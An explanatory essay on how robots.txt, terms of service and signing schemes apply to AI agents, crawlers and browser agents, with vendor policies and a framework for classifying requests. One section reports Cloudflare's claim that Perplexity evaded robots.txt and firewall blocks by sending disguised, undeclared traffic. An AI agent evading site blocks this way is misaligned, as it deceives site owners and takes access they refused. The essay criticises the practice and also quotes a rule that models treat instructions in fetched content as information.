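# Robots.txt, terms of service and other website signals addressed to AI agents

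## What websites tell automated visitors, and who the visitors are

Website owners publish instructions for software. The oldest and best known are in robots.txt, a plain text file in which owners ask automated programs to stay out of parts of a site. Newer ones include clauses about AI in a site's terms of service, labels about AI training, and files written for language models to read. For most of the web's history, the programs these instructions addressed were mainly search engines. Now they include AI agents, systems built on language models that open pages, click and sometimes buy things because a person asked them to. An agent works for its user, and the site's owner neither built it nor gave it the task. But the owner may have good reasons for wanting some machines to stay away, so the agent or the people who build it have to decide how much the owner's wishes count.

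Since December 2025, eBay's robots.txt has contained a "Robot & Agent Policy". Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) quotes the policy, which prohibits automated scraping, "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (LLM is short for large language model) and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". It is unclear whether this covers an agent that only compares prices, for example for a user who wants a second-hand camera lens. The agent is fairly plainly an LLM-driven bot, but it is not placing an order, and the grammar allows the phrase about orders to limit either the whole list or just its last item. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, had added a similar line to its merchants' files a few months earlier. According to Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025), that line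 bars flows that complete payment "without a final review step" and has no item for LLM-driven bots in general. Comparing prices seems easier to square with Shopify's wording, though both lists include "automated scraping".

### How software asks for a page

To request a web page, a program (the client) sends the site's server a short message containing the page's path, such as /prices/lenses.html, and some header lines. The server replies with a three-digit status code and, if the request succeeds, the page. A code of 200 means success, 301 or 302 redirects the client to another address, 403 is a refusal, 404 means there is nothing at that path, and codes from 500 up mean the server itself has failed.

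One of the header lines is the User-Agent string, which contains the name the client gives for itself. (In web standards, a "user agent" is the software that acts for the person using the web, classically a browser.) The string can contain more than that name. OpenAI's sample string for its training crawler begins like a browser's and has "compatible; GPTBot/1.4" further along, and the one for Google's hosted agents looks like Chrome's with "Google-Agent" added. Nothing in the exchange verifies the name, so anyone can send a request as GPTBot, as specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* points out.

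Automated visitors come in three kinds. A **crawler**, such as Googlebot, GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collects many pages on its own schedule for a search index or a training dataset. Nobody is waiting for the particular page it requests.

With a **user-triggered fetcher**, a company's server requests a page because a person's question to an assistant called for it. ChatGPT-User and Claude-User work this way, as does the fetcher for Google's NotebookLM, which requests only the addresses users have supplied as sources. Google likens its fetchers to wget, a simple download tool, and says they typically make one request on a user's behalf.

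A **browser agent** reads pages and also operates them, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Some run on the vendor's machines, such as the Cloud browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. At launch, that browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Others, such as the Claude in Chrome extension, run in the user's own browser and can reach whatever that browser can reach. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists credentials, email accounts, calendars and financial accounts as examples. Browser agents are much harder for sites to tell from human visitors than older bots are, because they drive real browsers and do things that people ordinarily do, according to *FP-Agent* (2026).

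*The age of agents*, by the infrastructure company Cloudflare, distinguishes crawlers from agents by whom they serve. A crawler does one repetitive job for the company that runs it, while an agent that somebody has told to book a cheap flight to New York is working for that person. The distinction is useful, but vendors do not sort their own software so neatly. Google classifies Google-Agent, which navigates sites and performs actions, as a user-triggered fetcher. Vendors also disagree on whether robots.txt covers a visit that a person asked for. Anthropic says all its bots honor the file, OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore them.

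### How robots.txt works

In 1993 and 1994, some robots (now usually called crawlers) overloaded early web servers with rapid requests, while others triggered scripts with side effects, such as recording votes. Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed that each site keep a text file at a fixed address for robots to read before requesting anything else. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) dates the proposal to February 1994, although *ANNOUNCE* (Koster, 1994), a message of 3 July, mentions a version Koster had posted the year before. On 30 June 1994, a majority of the robot authors on a mailing list agreed on a text, *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994). It provides for only two kinds of line, User-agent and Disallow, and describes the standard as "not enforced by anybody". Koster nonetheless reported that, for most robots in operation,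 support was already in place or had been promised.

The protocol had no official standard for its first 25 years. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) explains that, as a result, developers had come to interpret it somewhat differently. Google worked with Koster on a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, which published the result as RFC 9309 in September 2022. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) keeps the 1994 idea, adds Allow lines, and specifies what a crawler must do when errors occur.

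A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more User-agent lines, which give the names of the crawlers it addresses, and continues with rules, each of which is the word Allow or Disallow followed by a path. A crawler that wants to know whether it may fetch a page works through the file like this:

1. It looks for groups that carry its own name, ignoring capital letters. If there are several, it merges them.
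2. If there are none, it uses the group for "\*", the wildcard. If that is missing too, no rules apply.
3. It compares the page's path with each rule in its group, starting from the first character. A rule matches if the page's path begins with the whole of the rule's path. (Within a rule, "\*" stands for any run of characters and "$" marks the end of the path.)
4. The longest matching rule decides. In a tie between Allow and Disallow, Allow should win, and if no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

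Here is a short file for an imaginary shop:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Disallow: /prices/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Claude-User
Disallow: /prices/
Allow: /prices/lenses
```

Take three visitors, GPTBot, Claude-User and CCBot (the crawler of Common Crawl, whose dataset many open models use), and two paths, /prices/lenses.html and /account/login.

GPTBot has its own group with a single rule, a request to stay away from any path that begins with "/". Every path on the site does, so the request covers both pages.

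Claude-User has its own group too. Both of its rules match /prices/lenses.html, but the Allow path is longer (14 characters against 8), so Allow wins and Claude-User may fetch the page. Neither rule matches /account/login, so it may fetch that page too. The wildcard group forbids /account/, but it doesn't apply to Claude-User, because a group that names a crawler replaces the wildcard group rather than adding to it. The shop's owner very likely meant to keep all robots out of /account/, but would have to repeat the line in every named group to do so.

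CCBot finds no group with its name, falls back on the wildcard, and meets a Disallow for each path.

| Visitor | /prices/lenses.html | /account/login |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | stay out | stay out |
| Claude-User | may fetch | may fetch |
| CCBot | stay out | stay out |

The syntax has no field for a sentence like eBay's. A conventional parser extracts names and paths and ignores the rest, so a prose policy in robots.txt reaches only readers who understand prose. In 1994 those readers were people. One of the original sample files, for example, has the comment "Cybermapper knows where to go" above a line that admits a robot of that name. A language model can also read such a comment if its developers' software shows it the file.

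Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may fetch anything on a site if the server answers its request for robots.txt with a code in the 400s, such as 404 for a missing file. If the code is in the 500s, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits, though after a long outage (the standard's example is 30 days) it may proceed as if the file did not exist. If a site owner's firewall refuses a crawler every file, including robots.txt, with a code in the 400s, that crawler therefore has no rules to follow under the standard. Anthropic similarly warns site owners that blocking its IP addresses may not guarantee a lasting opt-out, because its bots then cannot read the file.

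A crawler may use a saved copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so a new rule may not take effect immediately. The file covers only one host, so a shop whose store is on a separate subdomain needs a second file there.

Owners' reasons for using the file have changed more than its syntax has. Koster wanted to spare servers, and RFC 9309 still gives only the reason that it "may be inconvenient" for owners if crawlers visit everything. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name GPTBot, which gave site owners a way to object to AI training in particular. Rijo reports that 5% of the world's 1,000 largest websites blocked GPTBot at launch and 35.7% a year later. The practice is less common across the wider web. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that about 13% of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026 had rules for AI crawlers. An owner worried about server load and an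 owner who objects to AI training can write the same Disallow line, so a visitor cannot tell the owner's reason from the line.

### Requests, contracts, blocks and guidance

Robots.txt is a request, and nothing in the protocol stops a client from ignoring it. RFC 9309, by Koster and colleagues, states, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." It warns that listing a private path in the file advertises the path, because anyone can read the file, and advises owners who need to control access to use a security measure such as a password.

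A site's owner offers its terms of service as a contract. eBay's user agreement had long barred robots, spiders, scrapers and "other automated means" without its permission. After changing its robots.txt, eBay rewrote that clause to name buy-for-me agents and LLM-driven bots. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* shows the old and new versions side by side. The wording of the agreement and the robots.txt file is now nearly the same, but the agreement applies to people who use eBay's services and carries whatever remedies contract law provides. Courts will have to decide whether it binds an agent that only looks at a page.

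A **technical block** restricts access without relying on the visitor's agreement. The server returns a 403 page, asks for a login, or presents a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs). Site owners often use these blocks alongside robots.txt, and OpenAI advises advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check robots.txt first and then bot protection. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) recommends a 403 against user-triggered fetchers in particular, since most of them ignore robots.txt. A server that blocks by User-Agent string will miss any client that sends a false one.

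Last, some files offer **guidance**. The main example is llms.txt, in which a site's owner points language models to the pages most worth reading. An agent that ignores it breaks no rule but may do a worse job. The file has little standing so far. In a developer-forum thread, *Adding of Robot.txt & LLMs.txt file in the Shopify template*, Shopify's staff called it a community proposal and said that no major AI provider had confirmed honoring it.

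An agent that treats a Disallow line as an access control gives it more force than the robots.txt standard does. If the agent also treats a login page as just another preference to weigh, it may try to break in.

### Whose instructions count

AI developers have also had to decide, in general terms, whose instructions a model should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls these parties principals and lists three: Anthropic, operators and users. "Operators" here means those who build products on Claude, not those who run websites. OpenAI has a similar scheme called the chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists its sources of instructions as OpenAI, developers and users, so neither company's list includes website owners.

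The site's owner is a **non-principal**, a party whose instructions the AI need not follow but whose interests still count. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions in search results, documents and anything else that reaches it through a tool "as information rather than as commands". For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply follow them, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance. The constitution also says Claude should use good judgment about the wellbeing of non-principals. In a negotiation, that means being honest and considerate toward the other side without representing it.

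A shop's robots.txt fits the first half easily, since it is text that comes back from a request. The second half fits less well. The people in Anthropic's examples, the other parties to a translated conversation or a negotiation, are present. The shop's owner wrote the file some time ago for visitors in general and will probably never learn that this agent visited. The owner's interests are just as real, but the agent has to infer them from the file.

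So eBay's policy is evidence of what somebody with a stake in the matter wants, not a command to the agent looking for a lens. It is strong evidence that eBay does not want software placing orders that no person has reviewed. It is weaker evidence that eBay would object to an agent checking one price for a person who might then buy the lens, although the words "LLM-driven bots" do count against the agent there. A Disallow line that another shop's owner wrote in 2009 to protect a slow server would be weaker evidence still, because that owner could hardly have had AI agents in mind.

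## Deciding whether an AI agent counts as a crawler or as the user's browser

Crawlers are supposed to check robots.txt before requesting a page, but browsers do not read it. When someone types an address into Firefox, it requests the page even if a Disallow line covers it, and people generally accept this. An AI agent that opens a page at a person's request resembles both. If it counts as a browser, the site's robots.txt rules were not meant for it.

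The robots.txt standard, RFC 9309, does not settle whether an AI agent counts as a crawler or as the user's browser. In Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*, published in the summer of 2024, the policy consultant Alex Kozak pointed out that the standard doesn't properly define a crawler and says only that "crawlers are automatic clients". Read literally, those words cover any AI agent. But the standard addresses the inconvenience caused by crawlers visiting a whole site. Kozak, who once worked on copyright policy at Google, argued that for decades people have understood "crawler" to mean software that requests pages in bulk and uses a method in its code to pick the next address. An assistant that opens the one link a user has pasted does neither. Kozak thought it might make sense to extend the standard to agents that users direct, or to write separate rules for them, but he did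 not choose between the two.

### Users before authors

Standards bodies have written down whom a browser should favor. Van Kesteren and Stachowiak (2007), in *HTML Design Principles*, advised the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group developing HTML5 to consider "users over authors over implementors over specifiers over theoretical purity" when interests conflict. Authors are the people who make web pages, and implementors are the companies that make browsers, which included the two editors' own employers, Opera and Apple. Under this ranking, a difficulty for users counts for more than the same difficulty for authors. The editors called their principles "pragmatic rules of thumb" that people have to balance against each other. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2023) more bluntly tells designers who face a trade-off to "always put user needs above all".

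The Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, took the same side in August 2020 with RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*. In it, Nottingham sets out the board's view that the IETF should favor end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties, including content owners. End users are human beings, though software may represent them. Nottingham's main example of a design that serves them is the browser. Without one, a site could ask visitors to download its own program and give it full access to their computers. A browser displays the site's content and runs its code, but keeps that code from reaching the rest of the machine. Because standards define the browser's role, several companies can make one, and a user who is unhappy with one maker can switch to another fairly easily.

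These texts are advice for people who design standards, and they give nobody a right to any particular page. Nottingham also counts publishers and sellers among end users, since the same person can be a reader and a publisher at different times. When end users' needs conflict, the advice is to keep the harm small. RFC 8890 is therefore a fairly good argument against a giant retailer deciding how its customers may view a product page, but a weaker one against a volunteer who doesn't want software reading the forum they run.

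Everyday tools already depend on this ordering. Ad blockers remove content the owner wanted visitors to see, reader modes strip a page down to its text, and screen readers read it aloud for people who cannot see it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla team leader, quotes Mozilla's vision statement for the web, under which people who use assistive technology "need not ask the site's permission". Some site owners have objected to such tools. The German publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus, and in 2020 Facebook threatened the small company behind the Friendly Social Browser, which changes how Facebook looks to its users, with liability under anti-hacking laws. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, warn that a site with the power to forbid such tools could also forbid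 password managers and screen readers.

All of these tools, however, act on a page that the user has already opened, while robots.txt concerns whether to request the page at all. Google Read Aloud is a closer precedent for an AI agent. It does much the same job as a screen reader, except that one of Google's servers fetches the page when a user asks and converts it to speech. Google lists Read Aloud among the user-triggered fetchers that generally ignore robots.txt.

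Users have sent voluntary signals of their own, with little success. From about 2011 the main browsers offered a setting called Do Not Track, which added a header to each request asking the site not to track the visitor. Most sites ignored it, and the W3C group writing the standard closed in 2019 without finishing. Defenders of AI agents could fairly say that some site owners now want a courtesy they refused their own visitors, but a volunteer who runs a forum is not responsible for what advertising companies did. The different fates of robots.txt and Do Not Track probably have more to do with incentives. Search engines that obeyed robots.txt also sent visitors to site owners, so both sides had a reason to continue, whereas a site that honored Do Not Track gave up advertising revenue and got very little in return.

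### Does an AI agent inherit the browser's standing?

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser with a built-in agent called Comet, has argued most openly that an agent acting on a user's request counts as the user's browser. In a 2024 comment to Wired, quoted by Kozak, a spokesperson said that when a user's prompt contains a web address, the system works as if the user had opened the page, copied the text and pasted it in. Cloudflare later accused the company, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, of disguising its software. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* quotes Perplexity's reply in August 2025 that user-driven agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific" and use it immediately to answer. According to Fast Company Middle East, Perplexity concludes that its agents should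 be able to reach anything the person behind them could.

Comparing an agent that fetches a page to a user who copies and pastes it works well for a single page. The site's server sends the page once either way, and if a reader may paste an article into a chatbot, it is hard to see why letting the chatbot fetch it would be worse.

Educated Guesswork extends the argument to agents that shop. Vendors pay Amazon to place their products high in its search results, but an agent can ignore that placement and rank products by what its user wants. People who shop on Amazon with the Comet browser do so deliberately, so they presumably prefer this to the shop's own layout. On this view, an agent is one more browser feature that lets people use the web on their own terms, and if a site could ban agents through its terms of service, it could ban ad blockers the same way.

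One objection to treating an agent as the user's browser is that the user may never see the page. Someone with an ad blocker still reads the article, but someone with an assistant may read only three sentences about it, so the owner loses the chance that this reader will look around, subscribe or remember the site's name. TollBit's *Google Just Told the Web What's Coming* (2026) reports that the click-through rate from AI services fell from 0.8% to 0.27% during 2025. TollBit has an interest in the matter because it sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, but a drop that large is bad for any site that depends on visitors. Still, ad blockers also cost owners money, and browser makers did not treat them as crawlers. The loss seems a better reason for assistants to link prominently to their sources than for anyone to classify them as crawlers.

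Scale is a harder problem for the analogy. TollBit gives the example of a user who asks for the best laptop deal and an agent that then visits 50 review sites, which "starts to look a lot like crawling with extra steps". The user picked none of those sites. The agent fits Kozak's description of a crawler rather well, since it requests a number of pages and its software chooses them, though a model judging which links look promising is not quite a fixed method in code. The case for putting users first is also weaker here. A page usually has many readers and one author, so a small benefit to each reader can outweigh a moderate burden on the author. But a research agent can put a small burden on hundreds of authors to answer one reader's question.

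Where the software runs matters less than one might expect. In a brief supporting Perplexity against Amazon's lawsuit to keep Comet out of its store, McSherry and colleagues describe Comet as three components: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and a set of models on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser exchanges messages with Amazon. The assistant may send Perplexity the user's request, some information about the page on the screen and possibly some relevant browsing history, and the models work out what to do next. McSherry and colleagues conclude that the user visits Amazon and Perplexity does not.

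Educated Guesswork finds that where the model runs is a poor guide to whether an agent counts as a crawler or as the user's browser. Perplexity could ship a smaller model with its browser and run everything on the user's machine, and Amazon would probably object just as much. A vendor could also leave out the model and send its own commands to the browsers it has distributed. Those requests would come from users' computers even though no user had asked for them. Some scraping services already route their traffic through household connections in roughly this way.

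The vendor's own interests are a more serious problem. Nottingham's case for the browser is that it protects people from sites and that they can switch to another one. AI agents have not yet earned that trust. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* observes that companies build these agents by modifying existing browsers, often without expertise in browser privacy, so small design decisions can do users enormous unintended harm. A vendor might also want the fetched pages for itself, to train a model or fill a search index. Educated Guesswork raises only the possibility that Perplexity trains on what Comet retrieves. The user's standing would cover the fetch that answers the question, but it's hard to see how it could cover the vendor's own use of the page.

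### What the vendors say they do

Four large vendors have published positions on how robots.txt applies to fetches that a user requests. All except Anthropic cite the user's request as a reason for an exemption.

OpenAI changed its position in December 2025. Until then, the introduction to its crawler page listed GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot (which serves ChatGPT's search feature) and ChatGPT-User as names that site owners could use in robots.txt. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* dates the revision to December 9. The new introduction lists only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, and the entry for ChatGPT-User has a new sentence: "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply."

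PPC Land took this sentence to mean that ChatGPT-User will ignore robots.txt. The wording is vaguer than that, and a site owner cannot tell from "may not" what will happen on a given visit. When Cloudflare tested ChatGPT-User in August 2025, the agent read robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed access. The sentence was still on OpenAI's page in July 2026. OpenAI is much firmer about its crawlers, telling advertisers that if robots.txt disallows access, "crawling will stop immediately".

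Google's exemption for user-triggered fetchers predates Google-Agent. It covers simple tools such as Google Site Verifier, which fetches a token to confirm that somebody controls a site. TollBit dates the addition of the far more capable Google-Agent to around the start of April 2026. Google gives the same reason for exempting all of these fetchers, which is that a user requested the fetch. TollBit credits Google with being open about this, since it publishes the agent's name and IP address ranges, but notes that the outcome for the site owner is the same as if the agent had quietly broken the rules.

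Perplexity says that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt, also because a user requested the page. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reported this policy in August, and it matches what Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired two years earlier.

**Anthropic** reaches the opposite result from the same starting point. Its older crawler page mentioned only ClaudeBot. In February 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Bots Make Robots.txt Decisions More Granular*, the company listed Claude-User separately and said that it too honors robots.txt. Anthropic says site owners can use Claude-User to control these user-initiated requests, but warns that disabling it may make their sites less visible in searches that users direct. The page covers Anthropic's crawlers and fetchers, and refers readers elsewhere for the browsers that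 the company hosts, which use the name Claude-Agent. A rule for Claude-User may therefore not apply to those browsers.

An assistant gives worse answers when its vendor honors robots.txt for user requests, because it has to tell some people that it could not open the page they wanted. The vendor can avoid this by claiming that user requests are exempt, but site owners then have to find another way to refuse access.

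### Five questions about a request

The vendors classify by product name, but a single product can do very different things for its users. It makes more sense to classify each request, and five questions cover most of what the arguments above depend on.

- **Who started it?** A person who names a page is browsing. The further the software gets from the person's own choice of page, the more it resembles a crawler.
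- **How many pages?** What matters most is the number from one site, and how fast, because the owner bears that cost.
- **Where does the software run?** A request from the user's own browser is some evidence that the user is in charge. It is weak evidence, for the reasons Educated Guesswork gives.
- **Who sees the result?** The browser comparison is strongest if the person sees the page, or an answer drawn from it, right away.
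- **Does anyone keep a copy?** If the vendor stores the page for training or for a search index, it is collecting pages, whoever asked for them.

I would give the most weight to the number of pages and the copy, since those are what owners have generally objected to.

 

A site's server can detect only an agent's name, IP address and request rate, so the agent's vendor has to answer most of these questions itself.

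| | Summary of one page | Research run over 300 pages | Daily price check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The user, for that page | The user started the run, and the software picked the pages | The user once, then a timer |
| Pages | 1 | 300 | 1 a day |
| Where it runs | The vendor's server or the user's browser | Usually the vendor's servers | Usually the vendor's servers |
| Who sees the result | The user, at once | The user sees a report, and few of the pages | The user, when the price changes |
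| Copy | Not needed after the answer | Needed during the run | Yesterday's price |
| Closer to | A browser | A crawler | A browser, with a duty to check |

The easy case is a user who pastes a link to a lens review and asks for a summary. Perplexity's comparison to copying and pasting the text fits, as does Google's description of a fetcher as a program that typically makes a single request for a user. The site's owner probably wrote any general Disallow under the wildcard with search engines in mind, so it is weak evidence of whether they object to this visit.

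The case is different when a site's robots.txt file disallows Claude-User or ChatGPT-User by name, because the owner is then objecting to a client that visits only when a person asks. Southern reports TollBit's finding that 26% of North American sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 9% in Europe. Calling the agent a browser does not remove this objection, but it leaves open how much the objection should weigh against what the user wants.

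A research run, in which the user types one question and the agent chooses 300 pages to read, is closer to crawling than to browsing. No person will open most of those pages. If they come from 300 different sites, each server handles one extra request, which is a negligible load. If 200 come from the same forum, its server gets the kind of load that robots.txt was meant to prevent. The agent should therefore read and obey robots.txt before following links it picked itself, and space out its requests to any one site. Opening pages that the user named in the question can still count as browsing. Because obeying robots.txt may leave gaps, such as the cheapest shop missing from a report on lens prices, the agent should list the sites it skipped so that the user can look at them.

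**A daily check** falls between a crawler and the user's browser. Suppose the user wants to know when a lens drops below $400, and the assistant looks at one product page every morning. If a crawler is software that works on its own schedule, the assistant is one, but it fetches only one page a day, and the schedule is the user's. Feedfetcher, on Google's list, is a loose precedent. Google describes it as "crawling" news feeds but classes it as user-triggered.

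Treating the check as browsing seems reasonable if the agent also rereads robots.txt, because the user isn't there to notice when the site owner changes the rules. Rereading the file adds one small request a day. If a new line disallows the page, the agent can stop and tell the user, who can still open the page in an ordinary browser.

If the vendor has 10,000 users watching the same lens, it could fetch the page once each morning and send them all the price, which would spare the shop 9,999 requests. But it would then be running a price-monitoring service on stored data, so it should follow the rules for crawlers.

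## Telling the website that the visitor is an AI agent

A shop owner may be happy for AI assistants to check the price of one lens but want to block software that copies the whole catalog. To tell the two apart, the shop's server depends largely on what each agent's vendor voluntarily discloses. A vendor can disclose nothing, put a name in the User-Agent string, publish the IP addresses its agents use, or sign every request with a cryptographic key.

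### Names and addresses

If a vendor does not identify its agent to websites, the agent looks like whatever software it runs on. If it works inside the user's own copy of Chrome, it sends Chrome's usual User-Agent string from the user's home connection, and the server has little besides behavior to distinguish it from a human visitor.

The easiest improvement is for an agent to declare its name in the user-agent string, as ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Google-Agent do, though anyone can copy that name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that the string can also affect how pages display. The developer of an agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, may therefore want it to look like Chrome but also want sites to recognize it as an agent.

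Websites can refuse access to an agent that identifies itself. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, visited the sites of 555 merchants with two programs that identified themselves, a simple client and a browser running without a window. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Some of those sites might admit a well-known assistant but not an unfamiliar research program, and some might have refused an ordinary browser too.

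Published IP ranges are harder to fake than a name, because the server can compare the visitor's address with the vendor's list. Google publishes such a list for Google-Agent, and according to TollBit, a reverse DNS lookup on one of those addresses returns a name under google.com. This works less well for small vendors, which often rent servers from a cloud company. The cloud company lists the addresses as its own, so little links them to the vendor. Buying a dedicated block is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. A list doesn't help identify an agent on the user's own computer, because the address belongs to the user's internet connection.

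### Signing a request

Web Bot Auth replaces the address list with signatures. It uses a pair of keys: whoever holds the private key can make signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but cannot make new ones. Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, wrote the current draft. If an assistant from a vendor that owns agent.example looks up a lens at shop.example, the process goes like this:

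1. The vendor generates the keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed path on agent.example.
2. Before each request, the agent's software assembles a short text. It has to include the shop's host name, the address of the vendor's keys, the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint that identifies the key. The software can add the page's path.
3. The software signs that text with the private key and attaches the result to the request in three extra headers.
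4. The shop's server reads the vendor's address from the headers and fetches the public keys from there, unless it has a recent copy. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches.
5. The server assembles the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If somebody has altered a signed part, or the expiry time has passed, the check fails.

The request looks roughly like this:

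```
GET /prices/lenses.html HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796083200;expires=1796083500;
    keyid="(fingerprint of the key)";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:(the signature):
```

Here "@authority" is the host name. The two times are in seconds, so this signature is valid for five minutes. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. A signature that covers only the host name is risky if it lasts that long, because anyone who sees it can attach it to other requests to the same shop until it expires.

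A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key that agent.example publishes signed the request. If the shop's owner knows which company runs agent.example, they can usually tell whose agent is visiting. Strictly, though, Meunier and Major say that the signature does not establish who operates the agent.

A valid signature doesn't show that an agent behaves well. A scraper's operator can register a domain, publish a key and sign requests correctly, then move to a new domain when sites block the old one. The protocol is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognize them.

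A signature also does not show that a user asked for the visit, because the protocol does not authenticate people or record what they have delegated. When a vendor ignores robots.txt, saying that a person made the request, the site owner can only rely on the vendor's claim. The vendor could also sign a statement of purpose, but Chowdhury (2026) notes in *terms.txt* that this would prove who made the statement, not that it was true.

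### The state of the standard

The IETF's *WG Action*, which announced the Web Bot Auth working group, lists protection against impersonation among the reasons for forming it. Progress was slow at first. According to the IETF (2025) minutes of a meeting that November, several participants objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem first. Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could host somebody else's public key at their own address. The current draft deals with this by treating the address and the key as a pair, so a server can't infer anything from finding a known key at a different address.

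The group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, and it is now on the track toward a formal standard. The draft can still change, and some deployed agents send an older form of the Signature-Agent header.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare itself as companies that sign requests from their platforms. Agents from these companies may not all sign, since TollBit described Google's signing for Google-Agent as an experiment that same month. Cloudflare also has a category of "signed agents". According to Cloudflare, its first members were ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and the cloud browsers of Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

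### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

On August 4, 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their pages even though they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare confirmed that the firewall was blocking both crawlers on those pages. As a test, it then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, gave each a robots.txt file that disallowed everything, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the domains, it gave detailed answers about their content.

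Cloudflare observed that when its firewall blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived with the User-Agent string of Chrome on a Mac, from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. When the firewall blocked the undeclared requests too, Perplexity's answers became less specific. In the same test, ChatGPT-User stopped when it met a Disallow line or a block page, and no requests from other clients followed. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the undeclared traffic.

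Perplexity disputed the attribution. According to PC Gamer, the company replied that Cloudflare either wanted publicity or had wrongly blamed it for millions of daily requests from Browserbase, which Perplexity said it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. According to Montti's summary for Search Engine Journal, Perplexity also argued that a system unable to tell helpful assistants from malicious scrapers would block legitimate services.

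The Browserbase reply reasonably challenges the traffic estimate, which depends on Cloudflare's method for recognizing one client behind many addresses, and Cloudflare sells bot blocking. The reply does much less to explain how content from the test domains, which hardly anyone else had a reason to visit, turned up in Perplexity's answers. If a Browserbase browser fetched those pages for Perplexity, the owner still had a visitor that didn't identify itself and was working for a company the firewall had just refused.

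Perplexity could fairly say that a person's question prompted each fetch in the test. That is relevant to whether robots.txt should apply, but it doesn't explain why the software had to use another name. ChatGPT-User also fetches pages for users, and it did so without changing its name.

### What disguise costs

If an agent ignores robots.txt but identifies itself, as Google-Agent does, the website's owner can see its name in the server logs, complain to the vendor, or block it with a 403 response. If the agent disguises itself, the owner loses these options because the agent looks like a customer using a browser.

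The owner is entitled to make this choice. They pay for the server, they may have licensed the content to somebody else, and the principle of putting users first does not oblige them to serve every request. The choice may be a poor one, since a shop that refuses shopping agents could well lose sales, but that does not justify the agent's vendor in tricking the shop, however sure it is that it knows better.

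Agents that disguise themselves also cause problems for people who don't use agents. If site owners can't rely on the names visitors give, they have to test every visitor. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* describes Precursor, a Cloudflare product from July 2026 that runs inside the browser and watches a whole visit, including mouse movement and scrolling. Someone who navigates with a keyboard or a screen reader may well look odd to such a system. Cloudflare expects that if blocking stops working, more sites will require an account to read anything, and free articles without a login will disappear. It attributes this to large-scale scraping and model training as well as to assistants.

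### Reasons to stay unannounced

Privacy is a good reason for some agents not to identify themselves, as Cloudflare itself argues. Its April post distinguishes platforms that send huge numbers of requests, which can bear the burden of identifying themselves, from people and assistants that each send a few. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand, and thinks both need anonymity. Identifying an agent can also reveal something personal about its user. If someone uses a browser agent because they can't operate a mouse, announcing it would hint to every shop that they have a disability.

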